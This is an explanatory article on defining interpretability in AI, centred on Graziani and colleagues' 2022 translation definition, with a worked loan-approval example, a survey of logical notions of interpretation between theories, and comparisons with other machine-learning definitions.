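# Defining interpretability in AI as translation into human terms without loss of validity

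## What does the definition say, and where did it come from?

In artificial intelligence, interpretability is the property of a system whose workings people can understand. The word also refers to research that tries to make systems understandable. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes interpreting a system as explaining what it does in human-understandable terms. In *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022) proposed a definition of the property that engineers, lawyers and philosophers could all use. The sixteen authors, from the technical and social sciences, treat interpretability as a kind of translation from the terms a machine works in to terms people can follow.

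Such a translation is needed because a machine learning model can be fully open to inspection and still be hard to understand. A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training fits to data. Anyone who has the file can look up every parameter and redo every multiplication. In that restricted sense, as *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) points out, all models are transparent. But looking up a few million parameters does not explain why a network turned down one loan applicant and accepted the next. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) write in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* that researchers understand how such networks learn in general but still cannot explain the specific associations that a given network learns. A model that people can use but cannot follow is called a black box. The cause is usually complexity,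 though a simple model is also a black box to someone who sees only its inputs and outputs.

Researchers use the terms in this field inconsistently. Graziani and colleagues compare definitions from sixteen earlier works. Some use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, but more distinguish them, often reserving "explainable" for accounts produced after training. In some of these works "transparent" means the same as "interpretable", and in others it means that a person can break the model down into its parts. The 2022 definition has not ended the disagreement. Four years later, Rahman and colleagues report that the field still has no formal definition of either "interpretability" or "explainability". They cite the 2022 paper for the observation that meanings differ between domains, but take their own definition from another source.

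### A loan system with three marks

Suppose a bank's system receives three yes-or-no marks about each applicant (high income, low debt, clean repayment history) and approves the loan when at least two are yes. Someone who has watched the system for a while proposes a shorter rule that approves anyone with a high income. The three marks allow eight kinds of applicant, and the system and the shorter rule treat them as follows.

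| High income | Low debt | Clean history | The system | "Approve if income is high" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse | **approve** |
| no | yes | yes | approve | **refuse** |
| no | yes | no | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse | refuse |

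The income rule matches the bank's system on six of eight applicants. The *fidelity* of an account of a system is the share of inputs on which it correctly predicts the system's output, so the rule's fidelity is 75%. The rule is also a *surrogate*, a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one.

The rule's 75% fidelity is an average across two groups of applicants. When an applicant's debt and history marks disagree, income decides the outcome, and the rule is always right. When those two marks agree, income makes no difference, and the rule is right half the time. The figure also counts all eight kinds of applicant equally. If half of the bank's real customers had a high income and nothing else in their favour, the rule's fidelity on real customers could not exceed 50%. Two other rules, "approve if debt is low" and "approve if history is clean", also score 75%. Graziani and colleagues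 warn more generally that several different interpretations can fit the same observations, and that in some settings people can exploit that freedom to describe an unfair model with rules that look fair.

The income rule is a *global* explanation because it covers all applicants. A *local* explanation covers one decision, for example "approved, because income and debt were both good". *Interpretable AI* (Graziani and Muller, 2022) describes local explanations as true only for a single input. The income rule and the single-decision example are both *post-hoc* explanations, which somebody produces by analyzing the system after training, without changing it. A system is *interpretable by design* if its makers build it so that people can follow it without a separate explanation. The bank's system would qualify if the bank published its one-sentence rule.

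### Where the wording came from

The definition grew out of a practical problem at AI4Media, an EU-funded research network on AI for the media. Its computer scientists, lawyers, sociologists and ethicists were working on the same project and discovered that they were using different words for its goals, as Graziani told the trade magazine Computer Vision News in *A New Definition of Interpretability* (2022). On 29 April 2021 the network supported an online round table, which was scheduled to last four hours, according to AI4Media's announcement, *Towards a Global Taxonomy of Interpretable AI* (2021). The organisers invited eighteen experts from institutions in eight countries. The programme had seven twelve-minute talks and a panel of five experts who took questions from the audience. The resulting paper covers eight fields: law, ethics, cognitive psychology, machine learning, symbolic AI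 (the older tradition of programming with explicit rules), sociology, labour rights and healthcare research.

The organisers chose people for their publications on interpretable AI, their interest and their availability, and made sure that each discipline had at least one expert from outside the project. This is a sensible way to collect perspectives but weak evidence that the eight fields agree on a definition, and the paper describes no vote or formal procedure for reaching consensus. Much of the work came after the meeting, through a literature review, months of exchanges across disciplines and feedback from the journal, *Artificial Intelligence Review*. Graziani told Computer Vision News that the definition "can be changed."

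According to Computer Vision News, at least a month of back-and-forth went into the single question of whether the definition should mention human understanding. The argument against mentioning it was that AI agents also work in teams and have to interpret one another's plans without a person involved. Some definitions do leave humans out. For example, *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) calls system B interpretable by system A on a given input if their outputs differ by less than a chosen margin, and A could be a person or another network.

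The published paper gives two definitions of interpretability, and only the one for AI mentions people. The general definition, which is meant for anything at all, calls interpretability "the capability of assigning meaning to an instance" by means of "a translation that does not change its original validity". The AI definition calls a system interpretable if "it is possible to translate its working principles and outcomes in human-understandable ..." and to do this "without affecting the validity of the system". A later part of the paper returns to software agents and argues that they too need explanations from one another, but under the AI definition, an agent that only other agents can understand is not interpretable.

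### The wording, clause by clause

The word "possible" in the definition leaves open for whom and with what tools. For example, in 2023 the researcher Nick Cammarata managed to interpret 1.7% of the neurons (the small units that make up the network) in GPT-2 XL, an early language model from OpenAI. In October 2026, using modern AI tools, he estimated that about 70% of the neurons in a random sample of 500 have one main meaning, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, but the model had not changed in between. If "possible" means possible in principle, GPT-2 XL was as interpretable in 2023 as it is now. If it means possible with the tools at hand, interpretability depends partly on the state of research, and a model can become interpretable without changing.

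The word "translate" in the definition comes from etymology and mathematical logic. The Latin verb *interpretari* can mean to explain, expound or translate. In logic, an interpretation translates one formal theory into another while preserving its theorems, a sense the paper takes from a 1953 book by Alfred Tarski and two colleagues. Under the definition, the system may produce the translation itself, or an analyst may supply it afterwards.

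The definition covers both a system's "working principles and outcomes". Outcomes are the outputs that a system gives for its inputs, and working principles are how it gets from inputs to outputs. An account that predicts the bank's decisions perfectly would still fall short if it left out that the system counts marks. That is the natural reading, at least, and the paper's glossary supports it by referring to the process that generates outcomes. The paper's example of a transparent car makes this less clear. In that example, engineers think of pistons and how the parts combine into an engine, while legislators think of what the user knows about the car's "working principles", such as starting, stopping and steering. By that usage, a driver who has never opened the bonnet knows the working principles, and an AI system could meet the definition with something close to a user manual.

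The authors count graphics and tables as "human-understandable language", and they accept that what one person understands another may not. For wide use, they set the fairly demanding standard that the audience should need no prior training in how engineers build and tune such systems. By contrast, *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* aims explainability at end users and the people whom decisions affect, and interpretability at scientists, who can handle more complexity. User tests can check whether a translation meets the standard, but Graziani and her co-author Vincent Andrearczyk told Computer Vision News that everyone developing interpretable models still needed to do them.

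### Which systems count

Read strictly, the definition allows no loss of validity, so hardly any explanation of a large network would meet it. Graziani and colleagues describe explanations of models as lossy compression, and conclude in their discussion of ethics that interpretation "inevitably sacrifices meaning". They therefore add a relaxed version, which in some cases allows approximations of the system that keep its validity as far as possible.

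How far that is depends on how simple the account has to be. No rule that mentions only one mark matches the loan system's decisions more than 75% of the time, so for an audience that could follow only one mark, the income rule would keep as much as possible and would pass. But the complete rule, two good marks out of three, fits in a short sentence that almost anyone can follow, so for most audiences the income rule fails. The relaxed version sets no minimum fidelity and no limit on length, so it can't settle a dispute over whether an approximation is good enough.

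The paper then names three families of interpretable systems. Some are inherently interpretable because they are small and simple, such as short decision trees or linear models with few terms. In the second family, designers make interpretability one of the system's tasks, either by constraining the model's form or by training it to give explanations along with its predictions. The third family is black boxes explained by post-hoc methods.

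Whether a system belongs to that last family depends partly on what people have done to it. In the paper's classification, a black-box model has none of the properties under discussion on its own, but it counts as interpretable once somebody has explained it. Rahman and colleagues note that training a network to explain itself does not make it readable in the way a small decision tree is, and that researchers still have to check its explanations.

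The Graziani paper contradicts itself on local explanations. The text says that local techniques are preferable for achieving interpretability because they let users interpret a system's outcomes. But a table a few pages later, which marks the properties each family of techniques provides, has a dash under "interpretability" for all four local families: local surrogates, saliency maps (which highlight the pixels that mattered to a prediction), counterfactual examples (the smallest change to an input that would change the output as desired) and adversarial examples (inputs with small deliberate alterations that make the model err). The journal's typeset copy has the same dashes as the web version, so they are not a conversion error.

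One possible rationale is that a local explanation that is true only for a single input translates one outcome but not the working principles, which the definition also requires. For example, "Approved, because income and debt were both good" does not show what will happen to the next applicant. But the table also lists two global families, dependency plots and feature-importance scores, as not providing interpretability, so locality cannot be the whole reason. The glossary entry cited in the text also covers the process behind "one or multiple" outcomes, which includes single decisions. A mistake in the table seems at least as likely. Either way, the paper is inconsistent about a common case. It classes a black box explained only through local surrogates as a post-hoc interpretable system, but its table lists local surrogates as providing no interpretability.

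### What must the translation leave unaffected?

The definition depends mostly on its last condition, that validity is not lost, but the paper never defines "validity". The text gives some support to three readings: faithfulness to the system, performance, and fitness for purpose.

If validity means truth to the system, a translation preserves it when its claims about the system are true. "Approve when at least two marks are good" meets this standard. "Approve if income is high" fails because it gets two kinds of applicant wrong and credits income in cases where income made no difference. For example, an applicant with three good marks would have got the loan on debt and history alone. High fidelity is not enough to meet the standard. A list of the eight decisions has 100% fidelity but doesn't show that the system counts good marks. It lacks *faithfulness*, which means reflecting how a system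 actually reaches its outputs.

The performance requirement is that the system should do its job as well after the translation as before. Post-hoc explanations always meet it, because writing an explanation doesn't change the system. Even a false report that the bank approves people born on a Tuesday would leave performance unchanged. The requirement matters when someone changes the system to make it understandable. Suppose that applicants with at least two good marks repay their loans and the others default. The original system is right about all eight kinds of applicant. If the bank replaces it with the rule "approve if income is high", the new system is right about only six. That rule is a false description of the original system but a true description of its replacement. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes the same tradeoff in real systems: a separate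 explanatory model can accompany whichever AI performs best but inherently differs from how that AI operates, while models that people can read directly may perform less well.

Fitness for purpose means that the system is still suitable for what people use it for. Accuracy on past records is only part of that. Graziani and colleagues retell the well-known case of a 2015 model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. The model performed well, but it rated patients who also had asthma as being at lower risk than the others, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Doctors had been treating those patients so promptly that fewer of them died, and the model had learned this pattern from the records. Physicians saw the problem as soon as an analysis brought up the misleading feature, because it was a clinical term. That translation described the model accurately and did not change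 its performance or its fitness for purpose, since the model was already unfit. The definition requires only that translation preserve validity, so a bad system can still be fully interpretable.

An accurate translation can also do harm. The paper mentions that people could game a system that predicts grades if they knew its full logic. Applicants could do the same to the bank once it publishes the two-out-of-three rule. Someone with a high income, heavy debts and a poor history can move the debts into a relative's name for a week and get the second good mark. The published rule still describes the software accurately, and the unchanged software still gets the same score on last year's records, but it now predicts repayment less accurately because publishing the translation let applicants game it.

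The authors most likely meant validity as truth to the system. They derive the clause from logic, where a translation must preserve theorems, and their relaxed version allows approximations that preserve validity to a degree, which makes sense if an account can be more or less valid. But the final wording refers to the validity "of the system", which suggests a property of the system itself, and a poor description does not make a system's software less accurate. The authors seem to have applied a condition on translations to the thing being translated.

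## What does logic mean by a translation that preserves validity?

Graziani and colleagues borrowed their logical notion of translation from *Undecidable Theories* (1953), by Alfred Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson. Graziani and colleagues write that such a translation gives the original theory its meaning and may lead to a simpler setting where the theory is easier to understand. Tarski and his colleagues had a different use for it, which Enayat's *Interpretations and Mathematical Logic* describes as proving theories undecidable. A theory is undecidable if no mechanical procedure can sort its theorems from its other sentences, and proving this requires surprisingly little of a translation.

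### Theories and translations between them

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a list of axioms and some rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule. A theorem is the last sentence of a proof, and logicians say that the theory "proves" it. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, has an axiom that 0 is not the successor of any number (the successor of a number is the next one). The theorem that 0 is not the successor of 0 follows from that axiom in one step. Someone can check a proof like this without knowing what the symbols mean.

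A *relative interpretation* of a theory U in a theory V is a translation from U's language into V's such that, whenever U proves a sentence, V proves its translation. The translator picks a formula of V, the domain formula, to mark out which of V's objects will stand in for U's objects, and a formula of V to translate each basic predicate of U. "Not", "and" and "if" stay as they are. "Every" and "some" need a restriction, because V may be about many more things than U, so "every x" becomes "every x that satisfies the domain formula".

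Although U has infinitely many theorems, it is enough to check that V proves U's translated axioms and a few background facts, such as that at least one object satisfies the domain formula. Because the translation keeps the logical words the same, any proof in U then turns into a proof in V.

### Arithmetic in the language of sets

The language of set theory has one basic predicate, ∈ ("is an element of"), and no numerals or plus sign. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Interpretations* explains how John von Neumann translated arithmetic into this language. The empty set, ∅, stands for 0, and every other number is the set of all smaller numbers. Ernst Zermelo had earlier proposed a different coding, in which each number after 0 is the set whose only element is the number before it.

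| Number | Von Neumann's set | Zermelo's set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Consider the sentence "every number has a successor". If S(x, y) means that y is the successor of x, the sentence in symbols is

∀x ∃y S(x, y)

where ∀x means "for every x" and ∃y means "there is a y". In von Neumann's coding, the successor of x contains everything in x and also x itself. S(x, y) therefore becomes ∀z (z ∈ y ↔ (z ∈ x ∨ z = x)), where ↔ means "if and only if" and ∨ means "or". With N(x) as the domain formula, the whole translation is

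∀x (N(x) → ∃y (N(y) ∧ ∀z (z ∈ y ↔ (z ∈ x ∨ z = x))))

In words, for every set x that codes a number, there is a set y that also codes a number and whose elements are x itself and the elements of x. Set theory proves this because its axioms let us form a set by adding x to the elements of x, and that set also codes a number.

The full translation would be much longer, because N(x) has to describe the number-sets without using the word "number". Among other things, it requires that every element of an element of x is an element of x. In MIT OpenCourseWare's version, the short axiom that adding the successor of y to x gives the successor of x + y needs six quantifiers ("every" or "some"), each with its own restriction.

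Zermelo's coding translates "every number has a successor" differently, as "for every set x that codes a number, there is another such set whose only element is x." Set theory proves this translation too. Both codings work equally well for arithmetic alone, but mathematicians generally prefer von Neumann's because it extends smoothly to infinite numbers.

The codings do disagree on questions that don't arise in arithmetic, such as whether 1 is an element of 3. It is in von Neumann's coding but not in Zermelo's, where the only element of 3 is 2. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in "What Numbers Could Not Be" (1965) that nothing about numbers could settle which coding is right, and concluded that numbers are not sets. On this view, arithmetic describes a structure that any objects in the right order can have. So a translation can fully meet the logicians' condition without being the only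 correct one, and some of its implications, such as 1 being an element of 3, come from the translator's choices.

### The usual sense of "valid"

A relative interpretation translates theorems into theorems. Graziani and colleagues call this preserving validity, but logicians more often call a sentence valid if it is true in every structure, whatever objects the sentence is about and whatever its predicates stand for. "Everything is identical to itself" is valid in that sense, but "There are at least two things" is not, because it is false in a structure with only one object. Most theorems of arithmetic aren't valid either.

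In *Relative Interpretations and Substitutional Definitions of Logical Truth and Consequence* (2020), Engler shows that a sentence is true in every structure exactly when every relative translation into the language of arithmetic with a nonempty domain turns it into a theorem of Peano arithmetic. "There are at least two things" fails this test because a translator may choose "x = 0" as the domain formula. The sentence then becomes "at least two different things equal 0", which is refutable in Peano arithmetic.

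If the AI definition used "validity" in this usual sense, it would require almost nothing, since every translation with a non-empty domain turns valid sentences into theorems. Graziani and colleagues must mean that the translation turns theorems into theorems.

### How little the condition requires

The translation must turn every theorem of U into a theorem of V, but it may also turn sentences that U cannot prove into theorems of V. Von Neumann's translation does this. Kurt Gödel showed how to express "arithmetic is consistent" as a statement about numbers, and proved that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this statement unless arithmetic is inconsistent. Set theory does prove the statement's translation. In the extreme case, V contradicts itself and therefore proves every sentence, so every theory is interpretable in it.

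Tarski needed the translation to preserve validity in only one direction, from U to V. If V is consistent, U must be too, because any contradiction in U would translate into one in V. If a consistent V with a mechanically checkable list of axioms interprets even a small fragment of arithmetic, V is undecidable. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, logicians found almost every known example of an undecidable theory this way.

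Solomon Feferman found a much stranger consequence around 1960. It concerns Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent", which in Gödel's coding means that some number codes a proof of a contradiction. If arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the new axiom is false, but by Gödel's theorem adding it causes no contradiction. As Enayat reports, Feferman showed that this enlarged theory is interpretable in ordinary arithmetic, so ordinary arithmetic proves a translation of every one of its theorems, including the false axiom.

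One way to prove this is to reason by cases inside arithmetic. If arithmetic is inconsistent, the new axiom is true and the translator can leave every sentence unchanged. If arithmetic is consistent, then so is the enlarged theory, and the translator can use a technique of Feferman's to define, within arithmetic, a structure in which all the enlarged theory's axioms hold. The translator combines the two cases into one set of formulas. Arithmetic can't prove which case holds, but the translated theorems follow in both.

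Feferman also showed that arithmetic plus "arithmetic is *consistent*" is not interpretable in ordinary arithmetic. So ordinary arithmetic can interpret itself with the false axiom added, but not with the true one. The false axiom translates into a true statement, but that statement is about a constructed substitute for the numbers, which includes extra objects that behave like numbers but are not any of 0, 1, 2 and so on.

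### Stricter relations between theories

*Interpretations*, an introduction on a University of Birmingham web page, suggests that the idea of interpretation is hard to pin down perhaps because there is no single idea. Logicians have defined several stricter relations. *Distances between formal theories* (2018) calls an interpretation of theory U in theory V *faithful* if U proves a sentence exactly when V proves its translation. Von Neumann's translation is not faithful, because set theory proves the translation of "arithmetic is consistent", which arithmetic itself does not prove. Faithfulness still places no limit on sentences of V that don't translate anything in U, such as "1 is an element of 3".

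Logicians call two theories mutually interpretable when each is interpretable in the other. This requirement adds less than it seems to, because two theories can meet it and still contradict each other. *Does relative interpretation preserve meaning?* (Engler 2018), a set of slides for a talk, gives an example. Set theory with the axiom of choice (which allows a choice of one element from each of infinitely many sets) and set theory with the negation of that axiom are each mutually interpretable with plain set theory, even with further axioms added to both. They are therefore mutually interpretable with each other.

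When two theories U and V are mutually interpretable, we can start with a structure that satisfies U, define inside it a structure that satisfies V, and define inside that another structure that satisfies U. *Bi-interpretation in weak set theories* (2020) explains that the last structure need not resemble the first, beyond satisfying U's axioms. *Bi-interpretability* also requires the last structure to be an isomorphic copy of the first, meaning that their objects match one to one with all relations intact. U must be able to define this match and prove that it is an isomorphism. The same conditions must hold when we start from V.

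Arithmetic and the theory of finite sets are an example. Wilhelm Ackermann used binary digits to read every number as a finite set. The number 5 is 101 in binary, with ones in positions 0 and 2, so it codes the set whose members are the sets coded by 0 and 2. The two theories are bi-interpretable if the set theory includes a suitable axiom about finite sets. Enayat and two colleagues proved that they are only mutually interpretable without it. Bi-interpretations are also faithful. If V proves the translation of a sentence of U, then U proves that translation translated back into its own language. The result is the original sentence about an exact copy, so U proves the original too.

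*Definitional equivalence*, also called synonymy, is stricter still, because translating into the other theory and back must return exactly the original. *A theory satisfying a strong version of Tennenbaum's theorem* (2023) gives the simple example of the theory of the integers with plus and the theory of the integers with minus. One can define x − y as the number that gives x when added to y, and x + y as x − ((y − y) − y), so the theories differ only in vocabulary.

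How much the extra strictness matters depends on the purpose. *Teasing Definitional Equivalence and Bi-Interpretability Apart* (2025) suggests that for most mathematical purposes, bi-interpretability is already good evidence that two theories are informally equivalent. In *When Bi-interpretability Implies Synonymy*, Friedman and Visser (2025) prove that bi-interpretable theories that can handle finite sequences are also synonymous if both translations replace single objects with single objects and leave "equals" as "equals". They also show that the requirement on "equals" can't be dropped for even one translation, by giving two bi-interpretable theories that are not synonymous although only one of the translations changes "equals".

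### Does preserving theorems preserve meaning?

Arana (2022), in *Meaning and interpretation in mathematics*, quotes Henri Poincaré, who in 1891 compared translating non-Euclidean geometry into ordinary geometry to translating a German text with a German-French dictionary. Arana thinks the comparison goes too far. People usually consult a dictionary to find out what words mean, so the comparison suggests that interpretation preserves meaning. But some geometrical theories are mutually interpretable with algebraic ones. If interpretation preserved meaning, a proof of a geometrical theorem could use algebra freely and still count as purely geometrical, and the distinction mathematicians draw when they look for "pure" proofs would disappear.

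Arana's other reason concerns complex numbers, which mathematicians translate as pairs of real numbers. No translation into the standard theory of the reals can use single reals instead. A pair of reals is not a real, so if the meaning of a term includes what it refers to, the translation changes the meaning. One reply is that meaning is a matter of use, and that in mathematics use consists of proof, so preserving provability is enough. Arana answers that adding a pairing operation to the theory of the reals makes it incomplete, so it no longer settles every question in its language. But the usual translation works with two variables at a time and needs no pairing operation, so this answer doesn't seem to address the reply.

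Engler uses Feferman's result to prove that an interpretation need not preserve meaning. Let I be the sentence "arithmetic is inconsistent". Arithmetic plus I is interpretable in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves the translation of I. If that translation still meant that arithmetic is inconsistent, arithmetic would prove its own inconsistency. It does not, provided that what it proves about numbers is true. So no interpretation of arithmetic plus I in arithmetic preserves meaning. According to Engler, faithful interpretations fail in the same way.

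The proof depends on the assumption that a sentence keeps its meaning when someone adds axioms to the theory. A person who equates meaning with use in proofs could reject this, because a new axiom allows new proofs. But then every new axiom would change what the old words mean, and two mathematicians who disagreed about an axiom would be using the same words with different meanings. Engler's argument seems convincing to anyone who finds that consequence unacceptable. PhilPeople's *Mirko Engler* lists a 2026 book in German in which Engler returns to meaning and translation in mathematical theories.

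### What carries over to AI

An AI system has no axioms and proves no theorems, so something else has to serve as its theorems, and Graziani and colleagues don't specify what. One possible reading uses statements of the form "input x gives output y". The loan system then has eight "theorems", one for each kind of applicant, and a translation preserves validity if all eight follow from the account that people receive. The two-mark rule meets this condition, but the income rule fails because it preserves only most of the theorems.

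The direction of the condition also matters. If the system is the original theory, everything the system does must follow from the account. The condition doesn't require everything in the account to be true of the system, though that was the most plausible reading of "validity" in the 2022 definition. Some accounts of the loan system meet one of these requirements but not the other.

| Account of the loan system | Do all eight outputs follow from it? | Is everything in it true of the system? |
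|---|---|---|
| "Approve when at least two marks are good" | yes | yes |
| A list of the eight decisions | yes | yes |
| "Approve if income is high, otherwise refuse" | no | no |
| "Applicants with high income and low debt get approved" | no | yes |
| The two-mark rule, plus "the system also looks up the applicant's postcode" | yes | **no** |

For outputs alone, the one-way condition is stricter than Feferman's example suggests. The eight statements settle every case, so an account that implies them all can't also imply a wrong decision unless it contradicts itself. It can make false claims only about things the eight statements don't cover, such as postcodes. The statements also don't cover anything else inside the system, so a bare list of decisions meets the condition.

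The AI definition also covers working principles, so the "theorems" would have to include statements about how the system reaches its outputs. An account that preserved a statement about every multiplication in a large network would hardly be simpler than the network, so somebody has to choose which statements to include, and that choice determines what counts as preserving validity. Even then the translation may not be unique. As with the two codings of the numbers, researchers have found rival mechanisms that fit the same network. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) objects more generally that mathematical definitions like Tarski's often rest on substantial assumptions.

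A stricter relation such as bi-interpretability would exclude the postcode, because every statement in the account would have to correspond to something in the theory of the system. But the reader would also have to be able to reconstruct the whole theory from the account, so the account couldn't omit any of the theory to simplify it.

None of these relations involves a reader. Some translations make a subject easier. Tarski showed that a mechanical procedure can settle every question in elementary geometry by translating it into the algebra of the real numbers. Others, like the set-theoretic version of "every number has a successor", make a simple sentence harder to read. In *Position*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) account for the reader with a condition called inference equivariance. It requires that translating an input and then reasoning as the user does give the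 same result as running the system and then translating its output.

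## How do other machine-learning definitions of interpretability differ?

The definition closest in wording to the 2022 translation definition comes from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Doshi-Velez and Kim started from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Both definitions require something about a machine to be put into human terms. But the 2017 definition does not require validity, so a clear but false account would satisfy it.

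At the time, most researchers relied on recognising interpretability when they saw it. Some called a system interpretable because it had proved useful in an application. Others declared a class of models interpretable, such as short lists of rules, and then looked for the best model in that class. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) reports that people still often treat interpretability as a "know it when you see it" property. Some physicists use the term for a model that a person can take in all at once, and others for one whose parts a person can adjust deliberately.

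### Starting from the person

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability when they can't fully state what they want from a system. They call this problem incompleteness and distinguish it from uncertainty, which engineers can often measure. People don't need explanations of how a machine sorts letters by postal code. But a bank may want to lend fairly, and fairness may be too abstract to write fully into the software, so somebody has to look at how the system decides.

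Doshi-Velez and Kim think experiments should determine what counts as "understandable". In the most direct experiments, experts perform a real task, such as diagnosis, and researchers check whether the explanation helps. In simpler ones, lay people predict a model's output from an explanation and an input. The least demanding involve no people and measure a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree. Using a proxy makes most sense once other experiments have shown that people understand models of that kind.

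Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation, defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". This makes interpretability a matter of degree and adds a requirement that the observer understand causes. On the classical account, something caused a decision only if the decision would have been different without it. Suppose the bank approves a loan for an applicant with a high income, low debt and a poor credit history. The bank would have refused the loan without the high income, so income is a cause of the approval. An observer who attributes the approval to some other applicant's clean history has not understood the decision, even if that explanation satisfies them. But the observer doesn't need to know every cause. Miller points out that most adults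 can explain to a child why a bouncing ball stops without going back to the Big Bang.

Miller credits this definition to a 2017 survey by Biran and Cotton, but others have taken different definitions from the same survey. In Graziani and colleagues' table of earlier definitions, Biran and Cotton call a system interpretable if a human can understand its operations, either directly or through an explanation the system produces. Silva, Freitas and Handschuh (2019), in *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models*, report that Biran and Cotton limit the word to a model's internal operations.

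Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, describe something very like translation. They define an interpretation as a mapping of an abstract concept "into a domain that the human can make sense of". A neuron that stands for the digit 3 is abstract because nobody can look at it, but people can look at an image. One method therefore searches for the image x that maximises

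log p(digit | x) − λ‖x‖²

where p(digit | x) is the probability that the network assigns to the digit, ‖x‖² measures how far the image's pixel values are from zero, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts against the image. Images found this way often look unnatural. They look better if the search also favours images that resemble real data. When Montavon and colleagues tried several versions on handwritten digits, the network classified every resulting image with full certainty, but only the versions with this extra help gave sharp, realistic pictures.

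Montavon and colleagues warn that the help can also mislead, because a search that follows the data too closely may produce a picture that hides the model's failures. A more readable picture can therefore be less informative about the model, and their definition doesn't exclude such pictures. They also say they want to characterise a model's behaviour without explaining its inner workings, whereas the translation definition requires that explanation.

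### Starting from the model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, denies that there is a single thing to define. Lipton argues that the word covers several distinct ideas and sorts them into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it. A model can be transparent in three ways:

- It is *simulatable* if a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time.
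- It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
- It has *algorithmic transparency* if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it always arrives at the same solution.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. Mathematicians understand the training of linear models well, but to perform as well as a deep network, a linear model often needs inputs processed so heavily that their meaning is no longer obvious. Even a readable part can mislead. In Lipton's example, the weight that connects vaccination with flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. People have none of the three kinds of transparency, so if they are interpretable at all, it is through the explanations they give afterwards. Lipton concludes that anyone who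 calls a model interpretable should specify what they mean by the term.

Rudin (2018) also rejects an all-purpose definition in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, because each field needs something different. Rudin writes that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the domain. For example, a constraint might force the predicted risk to rise whenever a certain measurement rises. With tabular data, it often helps to use few variables, because people can handle only about seven things at once. Rudin describes a spectrum from models in which people understand how all the variables work together to models with one light restriction.

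Rudin does not place a black box with a separate explanation on that spectrum. In their 2021 survey, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and colleagues write that review papers have "universally failed" to distinguish explaining a black box from designing an interpretable model, and that the terminology makes the literature hard to follow even for specialists. The 2022 definition covers both approaches.

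### Knowledge, explanations and mechanisms

Scientists often interpret a model to learn about the world. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) define the field as the use of models to extract "relevant knowledge about domain relationships contained in data". They judge the result by three criteria. *Predictive accuracy* is how well the model captures the relationships in the data, and *descriptive accuracy* is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. *Relevancy* means that the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. In genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different but consistent interpretations of the same model.

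"Validity" in the 2022 definition could mean, among other things, descriptive accuracy or predictive accuracy. The income rule has low descriptive accuracy as an account of the bank's system and low predictive accuracy as a replacement for it.

The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher argue in *What is Interpretability?* (2021) that people interpret explanations, and that talk of interpreting data or networks derives from this. An interpretation turns one explanation into another that is easier to understand. In one of their examples, a network classifies breast tissue. A traditional scientific explanation would deduce one of its outputs from general laws and the facts of the case, and most users would find that explanation extremely difficult to understand. On this view, a network can have a complete explanation and still need interpretation.

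In current research on language models, "interpretability" more often refers to an activity than a property. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, suggests that the word may first have meant designing systems that are easy to interpret, as it still does for Rudin, and now means interpreting whatever systems exist. Chalmers divides this activity into behavioural interpretability, which analyzes a system's inputs and outputs, and mechanistic interpretability, which analyzes what happens inside it. Mechanistic work can be algorithmic (finding the procedure that a network carries out) or representational (finding what its internal states stand for). Cammarata's work on the neurons of GPT-2 XL is representational.

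Researchers first used "mechanistic interpretability" only for algorithmic work, the study of circuits (small procedures traceable through a network), and contrasted it with methods such as saliency maps. By 2025, according to Chalmers, people often used the term for any work on internal mechanisms, including work that mostly identifies representations. Chalmers thinks that identifying concepts is not enough. If a researcher finds that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a system, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and either one could be a goal or merely a belief about what somebody else wants. Anyone applying the translation definition to such a system would have to decide whether "working principles" include its goals and beliefs.

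Maya Krishnan, another philosopher, doubts that the field needs the concept. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that the notion is unclear and that people mostly want it as a means to other ends, such as preventing discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim lend this some support, noting that once researchers had formal criteria for fairness and privacy, rigorous work flourished without interpretability. In medicine, too, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) report in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* that a panel of 37 cancer experts classed performance and generalizability as essential for AI-based biomarkers and explainability only as recommended.

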